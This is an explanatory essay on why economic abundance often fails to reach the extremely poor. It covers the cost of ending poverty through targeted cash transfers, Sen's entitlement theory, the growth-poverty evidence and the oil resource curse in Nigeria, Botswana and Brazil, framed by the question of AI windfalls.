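# Why abundance does not automatically reach the poor, and what that means for AI windfalls

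## How much would it cost to end extreme poverty?

People in extreme poverty cannot reliably meet basic needs such as food and shelter. The World Bank, whose count the United Nations uses to track progress, sets the poverty line at $3.00 per person per day. In 2026 about 811 million people, one in ten, live below it, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026).

In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock, Paul Niehaus, Leo Selker and Stefan Wager estimate that cash payments of $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world output, would bring the share of people in extreme poverty down to 1%. The world spends about eight times that amount on alcoholic drinks. The estimate uses a poverty line of $2.15 a day, which is older and lower than the current one.

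Growth in world output has not been enough to end extreme poverty. Between 1990 and 2026, average consumption per person rose by about 70%, to $22 a day, while the average among people in extreme poverty rose by 10%, to $1.95, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. Part of this difference arises because anyone who passes the $3.00 poverty line leaves the group, so the group's average can never rise above it. But that does not explain why the group's average has fallen over the past decade.

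### The line and the people below it

The $3.00 line is measured at purchasing power parity, an exchange rate that equalises what money buys in different countries. A person living on the line can buy roughly what $3.00 bought in the United States in 2021. In most poor countries, those goods cost well under $3.00 at market exchange rates, which is one reason ending extreme poverty would cost less in ordinary dollars than the number of poor people suggests.

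To find out who falls below the line, interviewers ask a sample of households what they buy and what they grow or make for themselves. Statisticians divide the total by the number of people in the household. This method treats food and money as shared equally within a family, so a hungry child in a household just above the line does not count as poor. Surveys also tend to miss refugees and displaced people, especially those in camps.

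The resulting counts can change because of new data or a new poverty line, even when people's lives have barely changed. In September 2026 the World Bank (2026) put the number of extremely poor people in 2024 at 824 million, 22.5 million fewer than it had estimated six months earlier, mainly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation. A larger change came in June 2025, when the Bank replaced the $2.15 line, in 2017 prices, with the present one. This raised the real standard as well as adjusting for inflation, and added some 125 million people to the count for 2022.

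According to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, about 2.3 billion people lived in extreme poverty in 1990. Most of the fall since then happened in two countries. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* reports that one of them, China, went from a billion extremely poor people in 1990 to almost none by 2015. Progress then stopped, and the global rate is the same as in 2019. If the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued, 243 million fewer people would be poor today.

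The people still in extreme poverty live in places where it is harder to reduce. Extreme poverty rates are below 5% everywhere except Sub-Saharan Africa and the World Bank's region of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. More than half of the extremely poor live in nine economies, and by 2030 the Bank expects 87% to live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in states that are fragile or at war, or in both. Mahler (2026) reports in *Extreme Poverty* that over half already live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak government.

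### Why the poverty gap understates the bill

The simplest way to estimate the cost of ending extreme poverty is to add up how far each poor person's consumption falls below the poverty line. This total is called the poverty gap. At a line of $2.15 a day, someone who consumes $1.50 a day adds 65 cents a day to the gap. In 2023, the global gap was 0.08% of world output, or about $85 billion.

Nobody could end poverty by paying exactly that sum, because nobody knows what each household consumes. The surveys behind the estimates typically cover between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000. A detailed consumption interview has cost about $416 per household in the Sahel, compared with about $8 for a short questionnaire on traits an official can check. If the detailed interview decided who got money, families would have good reason to understate what they eat and earn.

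Programmes therefore judge need by visible signs. *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* (Levitt, 2026) gives the example of two families with equal incomes, one with a tin roof and one with a thatched roof. The family with the thatched roof would receive more. An invented example illustrates the cost of such guesswork. Three people each live alone. Person A consumes $2.00 a day, B $2.80 and C $4.00, and the poverty line is $3.00. A and B have thatched roofs, and C has a tin one. The official in charge can see their roofs but not their consumption, and wants to be sure that nobody stays below the line.

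| Payment rule | A | B | C | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shortfall, if the official knew everything | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0 | $1.20 |
| Equal payment to each thatched house | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Equal top-up for everyone | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Basic income of $3.00 for everyone | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $9.00 |

The official cannot tell A from B, so both get a dollar, which leaves B 80 cents above the poverty line. That 80 cents is the cost of not knowing how poor each person is. The cost rises if C also has a thatched roof, because the official then cannot tell any of the three apart. If A, the poorest, had inherited a tin roof, A would get nothing under this rule.

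Suppose the official knows everything but has only 20 cents. That would lift B out of poverty but not A, who is worse off. A government that wants only to cut the poverty rate will therefore start with the people nearest the poverty line. Sahoo and colleagues avoid this by aiming to reduce the poverty gap instead of the headcount.

### What a feasible programme would cost

Their method replaces the roof with dozens or hundreds of traits, such as family size, schooling, appliances, livelihood and district. It uses surveys of how consumption varies among households with the same traits to set a payment for each combination, so that a given budget closes as much of the gap as possible. Paying one more cent to every household of one type closes the gap by a cent for each that is still poor and is wasted, by this measure, on the rest. The next cent should therefore always go to the type with the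 largest share still below the line. When the budget runs out, every type that receives money has the same share of households still poor. The payment to households with traits *x* is *c* − *q*(*x*), or zero if that is negative, where *c* is the poverty line and *q*(*x*) is the level of consumption below which a chosen small share of such households fall.

The authors fitted these rules on 60% of the households in each survey and tested them on the other 40%, because testing them on the same households would have overstated how well they work. They left out traits that officials would struggle to verify, such as total income, and traits that would be highly controversial to use, such as ethnicity, religion and caste.

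Sahoo and colleagues estimate that cutting the poverty rate from 13% to 1% across 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, would cost $211 billion a year. With perfect information about every household, the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost $52 billion, about a quarter as much. The $211 billion is still only 19% of the cost of a universal basic income set at the poverty line. The ratio of the cost with imperfect information to the cost with perfect information ranges from 1.3 to 14.7 across countries. Finding the poor is hardest where they are few. Where most people are poor, giving everyone the same top-up costs little more than selecting recipients. A simpler scheme that makes a single fixed payment to everyone eligible would cost 39% more, and one that selects recipients by region alone would cost 45% more.

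The world figure of $304 billion comes from applying the relation between the multiple and the poverty rate in the 34 countries studied to the rest of the world. An earlier version, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), used 23 countries with half of the world's poor and estimated that going from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. That was 5.5 times the reduction in the gap and, again, 19% of the cost of a universal income. The matching world figure was $318 billion. A draft from October 2025, with 19 countries, put it at $335 billion. The total has stayed near 0.3% of world output while the sample nearly doubled, so the choice of countries does not seem to drive it. But all the versions share the same assumptions, so their agreement is not evidence that those assumptions are right.

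The headline figure is less than the cost of ending extreme poverty entirely, for two reasons. First, the target is a poverty rate of 1%, which leaves some 80 million people below the line. The cost of reaching them climbs steeply, and reaching the very last household requires something close to a universal income. Second, the figure uses the old, lower poverty line. At $3.00 a day, the cost for the 34 countries rises by 64%, to $347 billion. If the cost rose by the same proportion worldwide, the total would be about $500 billion, a little under half a percent of world output.

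The $304 billion covers only the payments. Registering a household usually costs $1 to $3, and payment firms charge up to about 3% of what they deliver, so administration would add modestly to the total, except in countries that must first build identification and payment systems. Leakage, the share of money that never reaches its intended recipients, is a more serious omission. The $304 billion already includes payments that go to people above the poverty line, but not money that officials or middlemen keep.

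The calculation also assumes that people wouldn't change their behaviour, for example by hiding a motorbike to look poorer or working less once the money came. However, reviews by Banerjee and colleagues (2017) and Crosta and colleagues (2024) found that people who receive transfers tend to work and earn more. Their spending can also help their neighbours. Egger and colleagues (2022) estimated that village economies in rural Kenya grew by $2.50 for every dollar sent into them. It is uncertain whether this effect would carry over to whole nations. In the 34 countries, the programme would cost 16% of national output on average, compared with 7% for foreign aid in 2023, and converting so much foreign money could push up the local currency, so that each donated dollar buys less.

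Some of the gaps in the estimate are small. For example, paying $2.15 a day to every refugee and displaced person would raise the total to 0.32% of world output at most. Others are harder to handle in practice because households move above and below the poverty line from year to year, so the surveys need constant updating. The money would also be needed every year, and most of the countries concerned could not afford it alone.

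Niehaus, a co-author, also co-founded GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, so he clearly has an interest in the idea. But the order of magnitude would hold even if the details were quite optimistic. If half of every dollar were lost on the way and donors had to send twice as much, the cost at the $2.15 line would still be under 0.6% of world output, so a shortage of wealth does not explain why extreme poverty persists.

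### A claim on what exists

The economist Amartya Sen made the same point about food in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). "Starvation is the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat," he wrote, and he distinguished this from there being too little food. A person's access to food depends on their entitlement, which is the set of goods they can lawfully obtain by using, selling or trading what they own, including their capacity to work, together with any benefits due from the state. People starve when they can't get enough food by any combination of these means, however much food is in the shops.

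Sen contrasts a farm labourer on a money wage with a sharecropper, who farms someone else's land for part of the crop. Neither owns land, and they may be equally poor in a normal year. When the price of rice soars, the sharecropper can eat their share of the harvest, while the labourer must buy rice with a wage that no longer covers it. Barbers, weavers and rickshaw-pullers face the same risk as the labourer. People can starve even when the total supply of food is unchanged, because other groups have grown richer, bought more and driven up the price.

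Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. He argued that wartime inflation, speculation and panic hoarding made rice unaffordable, first for rural labourers and then for people who made their living selling things to the farming population. Subsidised food largely protected the people of Calcutta. Sen argued that shortage did not explain the 1974 famine in Bangladesh either, because it did not fit the figures for food output and availability, including those for individual districts.

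The Bengal figures remain in dispute. Bowbrick (2020), in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, argues that economists and statisticians have repeatedly refuted Sen's account, and accuses him of misrepresenting the evidence. If Bengal was short of food, as the critics claim, Sen was wrong about what set off the famine, and a government that followed his diagnosis might fail to import grain when it should. His account of who starves would be much less affected, because he accepts that a poor harvest can cause hunger by raising prices until some people's wages or trades no longer buy enough food.

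According to Sen, what a person can obtain depends on their work and its pay, the value of their assets, the prices of what they buy and sell, what they can produce, and their social security benefits minus taxes. These amount to four ways new wealth, whether from an oil field or an AI company, can reach a poor person: wages, cheaper goods, ownership and transfers.

Wages matter most at present, because nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their ability to work. Low pay is a bigger problem than lack of jobs. The employment rate for adults in poor households is only six percentage points lower than for other adults, but they earn far less. The World Bank estimates that raising poor workers' pay towards what comparable workers earn could cut extreme poverty by nearly half, while closing employment gaps would cut it by a fifth.

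When goods get cheaper, a given income buys more. The gain depends on which goods get cheaper, since a person living on $1.95 a day benefits from cheaper grain but hardly at all from cheaper air travel. It also depends on having an income, and food prices can rise when richer buyers compete for the same food.

Ownership brings income without further work, through rent on land, dividends on shares or a legal right to part of a country's oil revenue. A farmer's harvest is partly income from ownership and partly a wage. A rise in the value of assets, however large, does not benefit people who own none of them.

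Transfers are payments from a government, a charity or another household. Sen credits them with the absence of famine in rich countries. Unemployment in Britain and America was so high when he wrote that he thought starvation would have been widespread without social security. A transfer can reach someone with no job or property, but only if somebody else can find that person and agrees to pay year after year.

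## How far does economic growth reduce poverty on its own?

Economic growth can raise poor people's incomes without anyone having to identify them or agree to give them money. If every income in a country grew at the same rate, a person living on $2.00 a day would reach the $3.00 poverty line once the average income had risen by half. But poor people's incomes may grow more slowly than average, and many people start with much less than $2.00 a day.

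### The evidence that growth reaches the poor

Dollar and Kraay (2002), in *Growth Is Good for the Poor*, compared the income of the poorest fifth of each country's population with the country's average income. They used 285 observations from 92 countries over four decades, with at least five years between observations of the same country. On average, when a country's mean income rose by 1%, the income of its poorest fifth also rose by about 1% (1.008% in their preferred estimate). The relationship held across regions and decades. They found no support for Simon Kuznets's hypothesis that growth first raises inequality in poor countries and later lowers it.

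Inequality may speed up or slow down growth, which would distort a simple comparison between average income and the income of the poor. Dollar and Kraay therefore predicted each country's average income from its earlier income and growth, then related the income of the poor to that prediction.

*Growth and the Poor* (Lübker, Smith and Weeks, 2000) argued that an early draft of Dollar and Kraay's paper used equations with no sound basis in theory and seriously flawed data. Dollar and Kraay accepted that the data on income shares contained substantial errors. *Growth Still Is Good for the Poor* (Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay, 2013) used higher-quality household surveys, covering 299 periods of at least five years in 117 countries, and found nearly the same result. When mean income rose by 1%, the income of the poorest fifth rose by 1.06% on average, and that of the poorest 40% by 1.00%. Differences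 in overall growth accounted for 62% of the variation in income growth among the poorest fifth, and for 77% among the poorest 40%. The version published in 2016 covers 121 countries and reaches the same conclusion.

The objection to the equations is stronger. The income of the poor equals their share of total income multiplied by the total, so an estimate close to 1 means only that their share does not systematically rise or fall as countries grow, and it does not explain why. Equal percentage gains are also very unequal in money. Growth of 10% adds 20 cents a day to a daily income of $2 and $4 a day to a daily income of $40.

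The fall of extreme poverty in Asia adds to the case for growth. Ravallion reports in *Growth Elasticities of Poverty Reduction* (2022) that mean income in rural China rose sixfold between 1985 and 2011. In Indonesia, the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day, an older World Bank poverty line, fell from 69% in 1984 to 6% in 2015. Vietnam also reduced extreme poverty sharply after it began market reforms in 1986. In India, poverty barely fell until the mid-1970s, while growth was slow. It fell faster after the government began to liberalize the economy in 1991, although inequality rose.

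Growth in East Asia was so fast that the poor gained even as inequality rose. In the surveys that Dollar and colleagues used, average income there grew by 3.4% a year and the income of the poorest 40% grew by 3.2%, more than in any other region. In Latin America in the 2000s, inequality fell but growth was slower. The income of the poorest 40% grew by 2.3% a year there, about twice as fast as average income, but in Asia it grew by 3.7% a year in the same decade.

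### Why the same growth cuts poverty by different amounts

These studies track the income of the poorest fifth or 40% of a population. How many people cross a fixed poverty line is a separate matter, and it depends heavily on how unequal incomes are to begin with. Economists often approximate incomes with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of incomes follow a bell curve. Most people then have modest incomes and a few have very large ones. Under this assumption, the share of people in poverty is

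*H* = Φ( ln(*z*/*μ*)/*σ* + *σ*/2 )

Here *H* is the share of people below the poverty line, *z* is the line, *μ* is mean income and ln is the natural logarithm. The standard deviation of the logarithm of income is *σ*, which is larger in more unequal countries. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below *x*. The term *σ*/2 appears because very large incomes pull the mean above the median income.

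Growth that leaves inequality unchanged raises *μ* and does not change *σ*. The table shows what happens when mean income doubles in two invented countries that differ only in inequality. It also gives the Gini index, a common measure of inequality that runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1, when one person has all the income. Brazil's Gini index was about 0.58 in the early 2000s.

| Mean income | Share in poverty, *σ* = 0.7 (Gini 0.38) | Share in poverty, *σ* = 1.1 (Gini 0.56) |
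|---|---|---|
| Twice the poverty line | 26% | 47% |
| Four times the poverty line | 5% | 24% |

Doubling mean income removes four-fifths of poverty in the more equal country and about half in the more unequal one. The more unequal country would need a mean income 11 times the poverty line to cut its poverty rate to 5% without reducing inequality. If income per person grew by 3% a year, that would take 58 years, compared with 23 years in the more equal country.

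Inequality can also change as a country grows. If it rose from the lower level in the table to the higher one while mean income doubled, poverty would fall only from 26% to 24%. Few countries see so large a change, but smaller changes also affect poverty. Real incomes also don't fit the lognormal distribution exactly, usually in ways that make the formula overstate how much growth reduces poverty.

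François Bourguignon, then chief economist of the World Bank, divided changes in poverty into two parts: the change that would have happened if all incomes had grown at the average rate, and the change due to shifts in distribution. *The Poverty-Growth-Inequality Triangle* (Bourguignon, 2005) estimates that growth alone would have cut Ethiopia's poverty rate by 31% between 1982 and 1995. Changes in distribution raised it by 37%, so poverty rose by 6% even though the economy grew. In Egypt, growth outweighed rising inequality in the late 1990s, and poverty fell from 19.4% to 16.7%. But average incomes grew by 5.5% a year in the towns and shrank slightly in the countryside.

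Ethiopia's experience shows that growth does not always reduce poverty, but it can. Bourguignon counted 63 periods in which a country's poverty rate fell, and mean income grew in 52 of them. In 21 of those 52, poverty fell even though inequality rose. In another ten periods, mean income shrank but poverty fell because incomes became more equal. When mean income shrank and inequality rose, poverty fell in only one of 19 periods.

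Ravallion finds that when mean income rises by 1%, the poverty rate falls by about 2.2% on average, for example from 20% to just under 19.6%. The fall is 4% to 5% in countries with low inequality and close to zero in countries with high inequality. His figures for individual countries may be too optimistic, because rich people tend to understate their incomes or refuse to take part in surveys, which makes countries look more equal than they are.

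The effect of growth also depends on how poor a country is. Where many people live far below the poverty line, growth can raise their incomes for years before they cross it. As a country gets richer, more of the remaining poor live just below the line, and the same growth lifts a larger proportion of them over it. Indonesia benefited from this, but in Côte d'Ivoire the effect of growth weakened as poverty increased. A 1% rise in all incomes would have cut the country's poverty rate by 2.9% in 1985, but by only 1.8% in 2015. Each percentage point of growth therefore tends to reduce poverty proportionally less in poorer countries, which need the reduction most.

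### Where growth and poverty parted

In the 1960s Robert Lampman, an economist who advised President Lyndon Johnson on the War on Poverty, projected that poverty in the United States would disappear by 1990, assuming all incomes grew at the same rate. The economist J. K. Galbraith objected that growth would not reach some groups. Ravallion judges that Galbraith proved closer to the truth over the next 50 years. The official poverty rate was about 11% in both 1973 and 2023, although output per person more than doubled in between.

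The official rate makes the record look worse than it was. It counts cash income before tax, so it leaves out food aid and tax credits, which the government expanded over this period. The Census Bureau's supplemental measure includes them and subtracts taxes, medical bills and work expenses. When researchers apply this measure to earlier decades, using a poverty line adjusted only for inflation, they find that poverty fell. But much of that fall comes from government benefits, so it does not support Lampman's expectation that growth alone would be enough. The American poverty line is also several times higher than $3.00 a day, and the people below it are far better off than the extremely poor in Africa or South Asia.

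Growth has reduced poverty less in Sub-Saharan Africa than similar growth has elsewhere, according to *The growth elasticity of poverty* (2024), a World Bank paper covering 575 periods of growth between 1981 and 2021. The difference remained after adjusting for each country's initial poverty, income and inequality, so the region's higher initial poverty does not fully explain it.

According to the World Bank, the consumption of poorer households in the region grew by a larger percentage than that of richer ones between 2000 and 2019, but growth was modest for everyone. Someone who consumes $1.50 a day and gains 2% a year needs 35 years to reach the $3.00 poverty line. At 6% a year, a rate that most people in East Asia exceeded over those two decades, it takes 12 years.

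### Demand for poor people's work

Most poor households live by their labour, so growth helps them mainly when it raises their pay or the value of what they grow and make. An oil field can add a lot to national output while employing few people. If machines took over the work poor people do, output could also grow without raising their pay. Growth does little directly for people who cannot work and have no relative who earns.

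Studies of China and India support this. Ravallion reports that poverty fell at different rates depending on which sectors grew, even when total growth was the same. A given amount of growth reduced rural poverty much more in China than in India, probably because Chinese farming families had more equal access to land, so most of them could profit when crops brought in more. In Vietnam, too, the state gave families the use of farmland in the late 1980s. In India, urban growth helped poor villagers more after the 1991 reforms than before, as links between the urban and rural economies grew stronger.

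Comparisons across many countries give weaker support. Dollar and colleagues tested every combination of 17 policies and conditions, more than 131,000, to see which went with a rising income share for the poor. Most of the 17, including spending on schools and health, showed no consistent relationship. Faster growth in agriculture went with a larger share for the poorest fifth in 29% of the combinations. Dollar and colleagues think this makes sense because so many poor people farm, but it is not strong evidence. Data on whole countries may be too coarse to show which policies help.

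Growth can reduce poverty without creating many jobs. In *Opening Remarks*, Gill (2026) told a World Bank conference that employment has grown much more slowly than output, and that the gap was widest in East and South Asia. Extreme poverty fell most in those regions. When output grows faster than employment, each worker produces more, which makes higher pay possible but does not guarantee it.

Many workers in the poorest countries have not had that rise in pay. Narayan (2026) cites an International Labour Organisation estimate that 68% of employed people in low-income countries lived in extreme or moderate poverty in 2025. The World Bank also finds that employment in poor households fell in 88 of 138 economies between 2003 and 2024.

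Such figures have led some critics to reject growth as the main remedy. A plan for ending poverty presented to the UN Human Rights Council in June 2026 states that "economic growth has disappointed" and has done little to create jobs, according to Third World Network. It also questions whether ending poverty requires continued growth. The critics have a good argument for rich countries, where redistribution could end poverty at present levels of output. Their argument is much weaker for the poorest countries, most of which could not afford the necessary payments without growth or money from abroad.

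For the poorest economies, the World Bank recommends making farms and family businesses more productive and bringing more women into paid work, which it expects to produce the quickest gains. Better-paid jobs become more important as firms grow.

### Is growth still reducing extreme poverty?

The World Bank projects that the global extreme poverty rate will fall slightly, from 10.1% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2026. The projection relies on forecasts of national growth and assumes that this growth reaches the poor, so it is not evidence that growth still reduces poverty.

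The World Bank estimates that between 2019 and 2025, consumption continued to grow fairly strongly among poorer households in South Asia, hardly grew among the poorest people in Sub-Saharan Africa, and fell among the poorest in the region that covers the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Much of the stall in global poverty reduction therefore reflects a lack of growth among people who are still poor, and is not evidence that growth has stopped helping those it reaches.

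Mahler reports that only India, among the eight countries with the largest numbers of people in extreme poverty, has cut poverty substantially in the past decade. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania made modest progress, while poverty rose in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan. Some of India's measured improvement may come from better surveys, which have raised recorded consumption in many poorer countries. The World Bank (2025) added new Indian survey data to its estimates in June 2025.

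Economic forecasts give little reason to expect a quick recovery. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* that the World Bank expected the world economy to grow by 2.5% in 2026, the slowest rate outside a recession in nearly 20 years. In countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, the population grows by nearly 2.5% a year, so the economy must grow that fast just to keep average income from falling.

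These countries' populations are also growing rapidly. As their share of the world's population rises, the global poverty rate could rise even if the rate fell in every country. Mahler calculates that if countries continue on their present paths, the global extreme poverty rate will rise from about 10% to about 15% by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people. On those paths, 43 countries will still have extreme poverty rates above 10% in 2050, and 33 of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption.

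## Who gets the money when a poor country receives a windfall?

An oil field employs few people, so little of its value reaches poor households as wages. Most of the money goes to the government first. Around 2011, state oil companies controlled about three-quarters of world production. Where a foreign company pumped the oil, about half of any additional income typically went to the government, according to *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2017).

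Much of this income is rent, which is what someone earns from controlling something scarce, beyond the cost of supplying it. A sudden rise in rent gives the country a windfall, and what poor people get from it depends on the officials who control it. Economists call it elite capture when people with political or social power divert public or donated money. The resource curse is the tendency of some resource-rich countries to grow more slowly, or to be governed worse, than their wealth would suggest.

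### Nigeria, Equatorial Guinea and Botswana

Nigeria earned about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, at 1995 prices and after payments to foreign oil companies. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003), in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse*, estimate that income per person was $1,113 in 1970 and $1,084 in 2000, at purchasing power parity. Over those 30 years the share of Nigerians living on less than $1 a day, the World Bank's original poverty line, rose from about 36% to just under 70%. The richest 2% of the population earned as much in total as the poorest 17% in 1970, and as much as the poorest 55% by 2000.

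These are rough estimates, because Nigeria's economic statistics were poor. When the government recalculated GDP in 2014, its estimate for 2013 rose by 89%, so the older figures may have missed some growth. Even so, it is hard to find much benefit from the oil in the incomes of ordinary Nigerians.

Theft explains part of this. Sani Abacha, the military ruler from 1993 to 1998, embezzled $2 billion to $4 billion and hid it in at least twelve jurisdictions, but that is about 1% of what Nigeria earned from oil. Far more went into investments that produced little. The country's stock of buildings, roads and machinery roughly tripled between 1973 and 1980, largely because the government spent its oil revenue on them. By 1983, factories, many of them state-owned, were using only half their capacity, and this later fell to about 35%. The Ajaokuta steel complex, which the government started in the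 1970s, had still not produced steel commercially by 2003. Even useless projects pay the people who build and approve them, and higher public spending gave officials more chances to take kickbacks.

Equatorial Guinea had about half a million people when companies found large oil fields off its coast in the mid-1990s. Within little more than a decade, its income per person was similar to that of some European countries. Yet a 2006 household survey found that about three-quarters of the population lived below the national poverty line. Teodoro Obiang had ruled the country since a coup in 1979. In 2004 a US Senate investigation reported that the government, its officials and Obiang's family had held up to $700 million at one Washington bank. In 2017 a French court convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of buying property and luxury goods in France with embezzled public money.

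Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first large diamond deposit. Its income per person then grew by 7.7% a year until 1998, faster than in any other country, according to *An African Success Story* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2003). The first president, Seretse Khama, gave the state mineral rights, although rich deposits lay under the land of his own people, the Bangwato. His government spent much of the revenue on roads, schools and clinics. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that Botswana was unusually well prepared because its chiefs had traditionally answered to public assemblies, British rule had left these institutions largely intact, and the cattle owners who led the new state wanted secure property rights.

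That explanation is plausible, but economists devised it after the fact to explain one country. The diamonds also did not end poverty. Mining employs few people in Botswana, incomes are very unequal, and about 15% of the population still lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2015.

### How a windfall can do harm

A government without oil has to tax farmers, traders and firms. To collect much, it needs records, officials and some cooperation from taxpayers, who can resist if it wastes their money. It also has a reason to help businesses, because its revenue grows when they do. Oil allows a government to collect most of its income from a handful of companies instead. It can then keep taxes low, give public jobs to its supporters, and pay soldiers and police to control everyone else. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. Elections do not necessarily change this. Sala-i-Martin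 and Subramanian argue that Nigerian officials' access to oil money left citizens with little power over them even after military rule ended in 1999.

Monteiro and Ferraz (2010), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, found that Brazilian towns that receive oil royalties hired many more municipal employees but did not significantly improve the supply of education or health care. Incumbents gained a large advantage in the election that followed.

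A windfall can also draw talented people out of productive work. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) models an economy in which skilled people choose between running a business and trying to capture resource rents, or "grabbing". In a simplified version with invented numbers, each of 100 people can earn $10 a day by producing something. The government also has oil income, all of which goes to people who spend their time lobbying for it. People leave production for lobbying until each lobbyist gets $10 a day, the same as a producer.

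| Oil income per day | People who lobby for it | Output of everyone else | Total income | Total income if lobbying does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $200 | 20 | $800 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| $400 | 40 | $600 | $1,000 | $1,400 |

When lobbying is profitable, the oil adds nothing to total income, because every dollar of it draws people away from work worth a dollar. In the full model, total income falls as oil income rises, because businesses buy from one another and each one that closes reduces the earnings of the others.

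Institutions decide which outcome a country gets. Suppose that producers also receive some of the oil money, and let *λ* be the amount a producer gets as a fraction of what a grabber gets. If everyone is producing, nobody gains by switching to grabbing as long as

*λ* ≥ *R* / (*R* + *Nπ*)

where *R* is oil income, *N* is the number of skilled people and *π* is what each earns from production. In the example, *λ* must be at least 0.17 when the oil brings in $200 and at least 0.29 when it brings in $400. The larger the windfall is relative to the rest of the economy, the better the institutions must be.

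Mehlum and colleagues found evidence in national growth data that natural resources lowered income where institutions favoured grabbers and raised it where they favoured producers. Their 2006 follow-up, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, describes a "double resource curse" in countries where the windfall also makes bad institutions worse.

Exporters in other industries can suffer even if nobody steals or lobbies. Oil brings in dollars, and the government exchanges them for local currency to spend at home. This pushes up the value of the currency or raises local wages and prices. A cocoa farmer who sells abroad then gets less local money for each dollar of cocoa. Imported food also becomes cheaper, so farmers who sell at home face more competition. Farms and factories shrink, and they usually employ far more poor people than oil does. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the effect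 of natural gas on manufacturing in the Netherlands.

Nigerian agriculture fell from 68% of output in 1965 to 35% in 1981, and production of cocoa, palm oil and rubber dropped by about three-quarters between 1970 and 1981. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian doubt that the currency was the main cause, because Nigeria's real exchange rate hardly moved with the price of oil, and export industries did not recover when the currency became much cheaper after the early 1980s. They blame the way the government spent the money. Public spending created jobs in the cities, workers left the land, harvests fell and food prices rose.

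Indonesia, where extreme poverty fell sharply after 1984, also had an oil boom in the 1970s. Its government kept the currency competitive and spent part of the money on farm technology, supplies and advice. Dutch disease therefore seems to depend a good deal on policy.

### Is oil really to blame?

Countries rich in natural resources grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than others between 1970 and 1989, according to a 1995 study by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner. In a 2001 paper, they reported that the pattern remained when they removed unusual countries and adjusted for other influences on growth.

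Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian compared 71 countries and reached a different view of the cause. Once they accounted for the rule of law and the protection of property, natural resources had no clear effect on growth. But countries that depended more on resources had weaker institutions, which were associated with slower growth. A country whose resource share of exports was 29 percentage points higher grew about 0.36 percentage points a year more slowly. Over the 28 years studied, that would leave income per person roughly 10% lower, a serious loss but much less than the damage in Nigeria.

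Such comparisons cannot easily rule out that bad government also causes dependence on oil. A badly governed country develops few other industries, so oil makes up most of its exports. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian tried to reduce this problem by using resource exports from the start of the period, but government may already have been bad by then.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) dispute the claim that oil keeps autocrats in power. They followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800 for some, to remove the influence of lasting differences between countries. They found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

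Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that foreign companies kept most of the rent until producing countries nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. When they allowed for this break, they found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980. Their reply fits the idea of a rentier state, since a ruler can live on oil money only after getting control of it. But it rests on far fewer years of evidence, and the dispute is not settled. Haber and Menaldo also tested only whether oil creates autocracies, not what autocrats do with oil money.

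### Brazil's missing money

Comparing towns within one country avoids many of these problems, because the towns share laws, a currency and a national government. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas of Brazil that have offshore oil with 156 that have none. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, pays close to 10% of the value of its output in royalties, and municipalities receive about 30% of those royalties. How much a town receives depends largely on whether its coastline faces an oil field.

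The setting is close to a natural experiment. The rigs are many miles out at sea and get their supplies and specialist workers from elsewhere, so the oil affects most of these towns only through the money their local governments receive. In 1970, before nearly all the discoveries, the areas that would later have oil were similar to the others in schooling, housing and access to water and electricity, after adjustment for geography.

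For each additional real of oil revenue, town halls reported spending about 18 centavos on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport, 10 on health and 5 on payments to households. Caselli and Michaels then looked in census data and official records for the results of this spending. Rubbish collection improved, but areas with more oil revenue had fewer kilometres of paved road and a larger share of people living in favelas. Housing, electricity, water supply and the number of hospitals showed no clear improvement, and households did not report receiving more in welfare benefits.

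Schools did a little better. An additional million reais in 2000 was associated with about three more teachers and two more classrooms by 2005, although this result did not hold in a comparison of changes over time. The incomes of the poorest fifth of households rose by about ten centavos for each real of additional revenue per person. If the mayor had divided the money equally among residents, those incomes would have risen by one real.

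Caselli and Michaels call the difference "missing money" and suspect that mayors and their associates used most of it to enrich themselves and win elections. The evidence is circumstantial. An earlier version of the study (2009) linked very large oil output to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors, in news reports and federal police records. In 2008 investigators accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, then the largest oil producer, of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. Without the two areas that produce the most oil per person, the study's estimates change little but become far less precise.

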